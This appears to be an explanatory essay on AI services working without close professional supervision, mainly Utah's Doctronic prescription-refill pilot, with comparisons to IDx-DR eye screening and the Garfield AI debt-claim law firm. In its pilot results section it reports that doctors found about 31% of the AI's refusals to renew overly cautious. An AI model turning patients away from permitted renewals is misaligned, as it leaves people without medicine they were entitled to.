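highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of reviews without an error

| Reviews without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
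|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |

It therefore matters whether the 250 reviews are for each group or for all medicines together. If 2% of requests were for blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding, 250 reviews across all medicines would include only five for those drugs. Even if all five renewals were correct, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45%.

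Doctors can also only count the errors they recognise. If they recognise half, 250 clean reviews are compatible with a true error rate of about 2.4%. If one renewal in 5,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 78% chance that the first 1,250 included no such case. The reviews can therefore rule out frequent, obvious mistakes by the AI, but not rare, serious ones.

### What the pilot has found so far

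In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's refill pilot. The results rely on reviews by Doctronic's own doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

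The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favour, because a second opinion could change a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. A fairer test would also send a sample of approved renewals to a second doctor, who might reject some. Both doctors also worked from the information the AI had gathered, so they could not notice an abnormal blood test if the AI had not retrieved it.

The AI did not recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients whom the AI turns away needlessly, but it would probably also let more unsuitable renewals through. Reviews of the cautious version would then no longer measure the risk of the version in use.

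On 22 October 2026, the public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published Doctronic's reports to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September. That is about a quarter at most, far below the 72% in the earlier results, so the AI seems to have saved doctors much less work than those results suggested. The 72% may cover only requests that got as far as a recommendation, while other patients gave up, asked for a medicine that wasn't on the list or went to a doctor.

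In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. If these were among the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, the rate was at least 2.2%, above the 1.2% that 250 clean reviews would have allowed. A disagreement does not necessarily mean that a patient was harmed. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the disagreements analysed by then ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but patients and their doctors may not connect a later problem with a renewal. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

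Doctronic also cites a study in which its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' plans in 99.2% of cases. The study covered 500 urgent-care video visits, not renewals, and the company's founders were among its authors. The study is weak evidence that the AI can tell when a long-term medicine has stopped being suitable.

### Why the medical board wanted to stop it

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the service was running. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects and new drug interactions. Without that check, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press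 that he often finds a patient's health or circumstances have changed after six months, so an old prescription may no longer be suitable.

The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That answered the board's objection only for the first phase. The board was worried about renewals that no doctor reviews, which are the purpose of the pilot.

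The state addressed the underlying problem two weeks later in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has collected, but it does not reliably show blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a recent pregnancy. The AI can ask about these, but some patients will not know the answers. The office accepted that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

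The office still decided against requiring access to patients' medical records. It argued that many ordinary renewals also happen with little information, since doctors covering for colleagues approve requests in batches and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based on dispensing history alone. Requiring records would also exclude some of the people the service might help most. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, but let them decline both.

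The comparison with pharmacists is only partly convincing. An emergency refill is meant to last until the patient can reach a prescriber, whereas Doctronic's AI takes the prescriber's place. The office also relied on the list of medicines, which it said left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But Nonalgorithmic points out that the list includes levothyroxine (a thyroid drug) and sacubitril-valsartan (a heart failure drug), both of which need blood tests for safe use. The memorandum itself proposed requiring blood tests for some listed drugs, removing flecainide (a heart rhythm drug), and asking patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each refill.

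The state has since set up a working group with the board. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, and the service was still open in November. The original agreement was for 12 months and allowed one extension, but it is unclear whether Utah formally granted it.

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the wider programme also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two health systems had signed on. One new pilot lets AI issue first-time prescriptions for acne, though doctors must review every case (KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026)). In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, considers most of Doctronic's medicines low-risk but warns of this kind of gradual expansion. Each new task needs its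 own evidence, because a good record on blood pressure refills does not show that an AI can diagnose a rash.

### An older example: screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects light, before a person notices any loss of sight. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, image-reading software (not an LLM) that checks photographs of the retina for this damage without a specialist reading them. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software then recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in a year.

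Sánchez describes the main trial, which included 900 people with diabetes. The software detected 87.2% of those with disease that needed referral and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. At those rates, if 200 people in a group of 1,000 had such disease, the software would refer 174 of them and miss 26. It would also refer about 74 people who didn't need it.

A specialist sees everyone the software refers, so those 74 false alarms take up time but seldom lead to wrong treatment. Nobody checks the 26 missed cases until the next screening. That delay is tolerable because the disease usually progresses slowly, but it would not be tolerable for a suspected stroke.

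Screening also suits unsupervised software better than prescription renewal does. The software answers one question about a standard photograph and can reject a blurred image, and researchers can compare its answer with an expert reading. A renewal depends on facts the AI may not have.

A randomised trial also provides direct evidence that the software improves access. In the trial (Wolf et al., 2024), 164 young people with diabetes either had the AI examination at their clinic or were referred to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the others. The trial did not measure whether this saved anyone's sight. Still, although the software misses one case in eight, using it is better than referring patients to a specialist when most of them never attend the appointment.

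### Garfield AI and small debts

The closest legal example is Garfield AI, a law firm built around an LLM. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which covers England and Wales, authorised it in spring 2025. It helps businesses and individuals recover debts of up to £10,000, the usual small claims limit.

A plumber with an unpaid invoice, for example, can upload the invoice and the contract to Garfield. It checks the documents and drafts a polite reminder, which cost £2 at launch. If the customer still doesn't pay, Garfield can draft a formal letter threatening court action, complete the claim form and help prepare for the hearing. The plumber has to approve each step.

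The regulator set limits on Garfield that address known weaknesses of LLMs. Garfield may not suggest case law, which removes its most obvious opportunity to invent cases. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance like any other law firm. At launch, co-founder Philip Young, a solicitor, was checking every output and planned to move to checking samples. Utah has a similar plan for Doctronic, and a record with no errors would have the same statistical limits here.

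Clients of Garfield have a clearer route to compensation than patients of Doctronic. In May 2026, Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. But in August, according to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that denied a doctor-patient relationship and capped damages. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but its terms could make a claim harder to win.

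There are no independent figures on Garfield's error rate or on how much money its clients recover. A good evaluation would also measure the effect on the people its clients pursue. Cheap claims help a plumber who couldn't justify paying a solicitor to recover a £600 invoice. They could also lead to more claims against people who don't understand the court papers and never reply. Most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases didn't respond, and the court sometimes ordered payment when it should have refused. England may differ, but a tool that helps only claimants can put defendants at an even greater disadvantage.

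### Rules against unauthorised practice

Garfield needed authorisation because English law reserves certain tasks, including conducting a court case, for authorised people. General legal advice is not reserved, so a company doesn't have to become a law firm to offer a chatbot that answers legal questions. The company still has to follow consumer law and may not pretend to be a solicitor.

Nearly all American states prohibit people without a licence from practising law, and most courts treat advice about a particular person's situation as part of legal practice. Anyone may publish that Texas generally gives people two years to sue over an injury, but asking a woman about her accident and then telling her that her claim expires on 4 March is much closer to legal advice. A chatbot can easily move from general information to legal advice, because users type in their own facts and expect an answer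 that fits them.

Legislators wrote the rules on practising law for people, so when a chatbot gives legal advice, a court would have to decide whether the company behind it is practising law or just selling a product. Texas faced a similar question in 1999, when a federal judge banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped users fill in legal documents. Within months, the state's legislature exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. That exemption has not been tested on chatbots that give personal advice.

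In March 2026, an American subsidiary of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had settled. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on that allegation.

Another approach is to punish companies for false promises. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", because the company had never tested whether its answers were as good as a lawyer's. In 2025 the commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. Such penalties give companies a reason to test their products, whereas a licensing rule prohibits good and bad advice alike. But they offer little protection against a chatbot that is often wrong if the company behind it makes no promises.

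Medicine has similar licensing laws, so Utah had to suspend some of them for Doctronic. These laws exist for a good reason, since patients and clients can't easily judge the advice they receive. But they also protect professionals from competition, and a strict ban would leave many people with no advice at all.

### When some help is better than none

The case for unsupervised services is strongest in law. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans got no help or not enough help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. For a tenant facing eviction without a lawyer, the alternatives to a chatbot are guesswork, a court leaflet or advice from a friend. Even a fairly unreliable tool could be an improvement if it gets the tenant to reply to the court on time. But it could also make things worse by inventing a defence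 or leading the tenant to turn down a reasonable settlement.

Running out of a drug can be dangerous too. Utah's office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including its cost. A quick renewal can't help people who stop taking a drug because of side effects, can't afford it, or have never had a diagnosis.

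These services remove a person who knows the case. A doctor who sees a patient about a refill may notice swollen ankles that the patient considers too minor to mention. A lawyer who hears about a rent dispute may ask about the broken heating and find that the landlord owes the tenant money. A chatbot can ask such questions, but it can't see the ankles, and the patient may not know which details matter. Many professionals don't know the case well either, particularly doctors who are covering for a colleague and working through a queue of refill requests.

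Whether the service does more good than harm therefore depends on who uses it. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 Doctronic users would otherwise have gone without their medicine, and the other 700 would have seen a doctor. The service benefits patients overall only if the first group's average gain is more than 2.3 times the second group's average loss. If the proportions were reversed, it would be worthwhile even if the average loss were twice the average gain.

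Utah could use the pilot to measure what patients gain and lose. Doctronic could ask users what they would have done without the service, and the state could offer a randomly chosen group of them a free appointment with a doctor who has their full records. The share of renewals those doctors would have changed or stopped would show how much patients lose when nobody who knows their case reviews the request.
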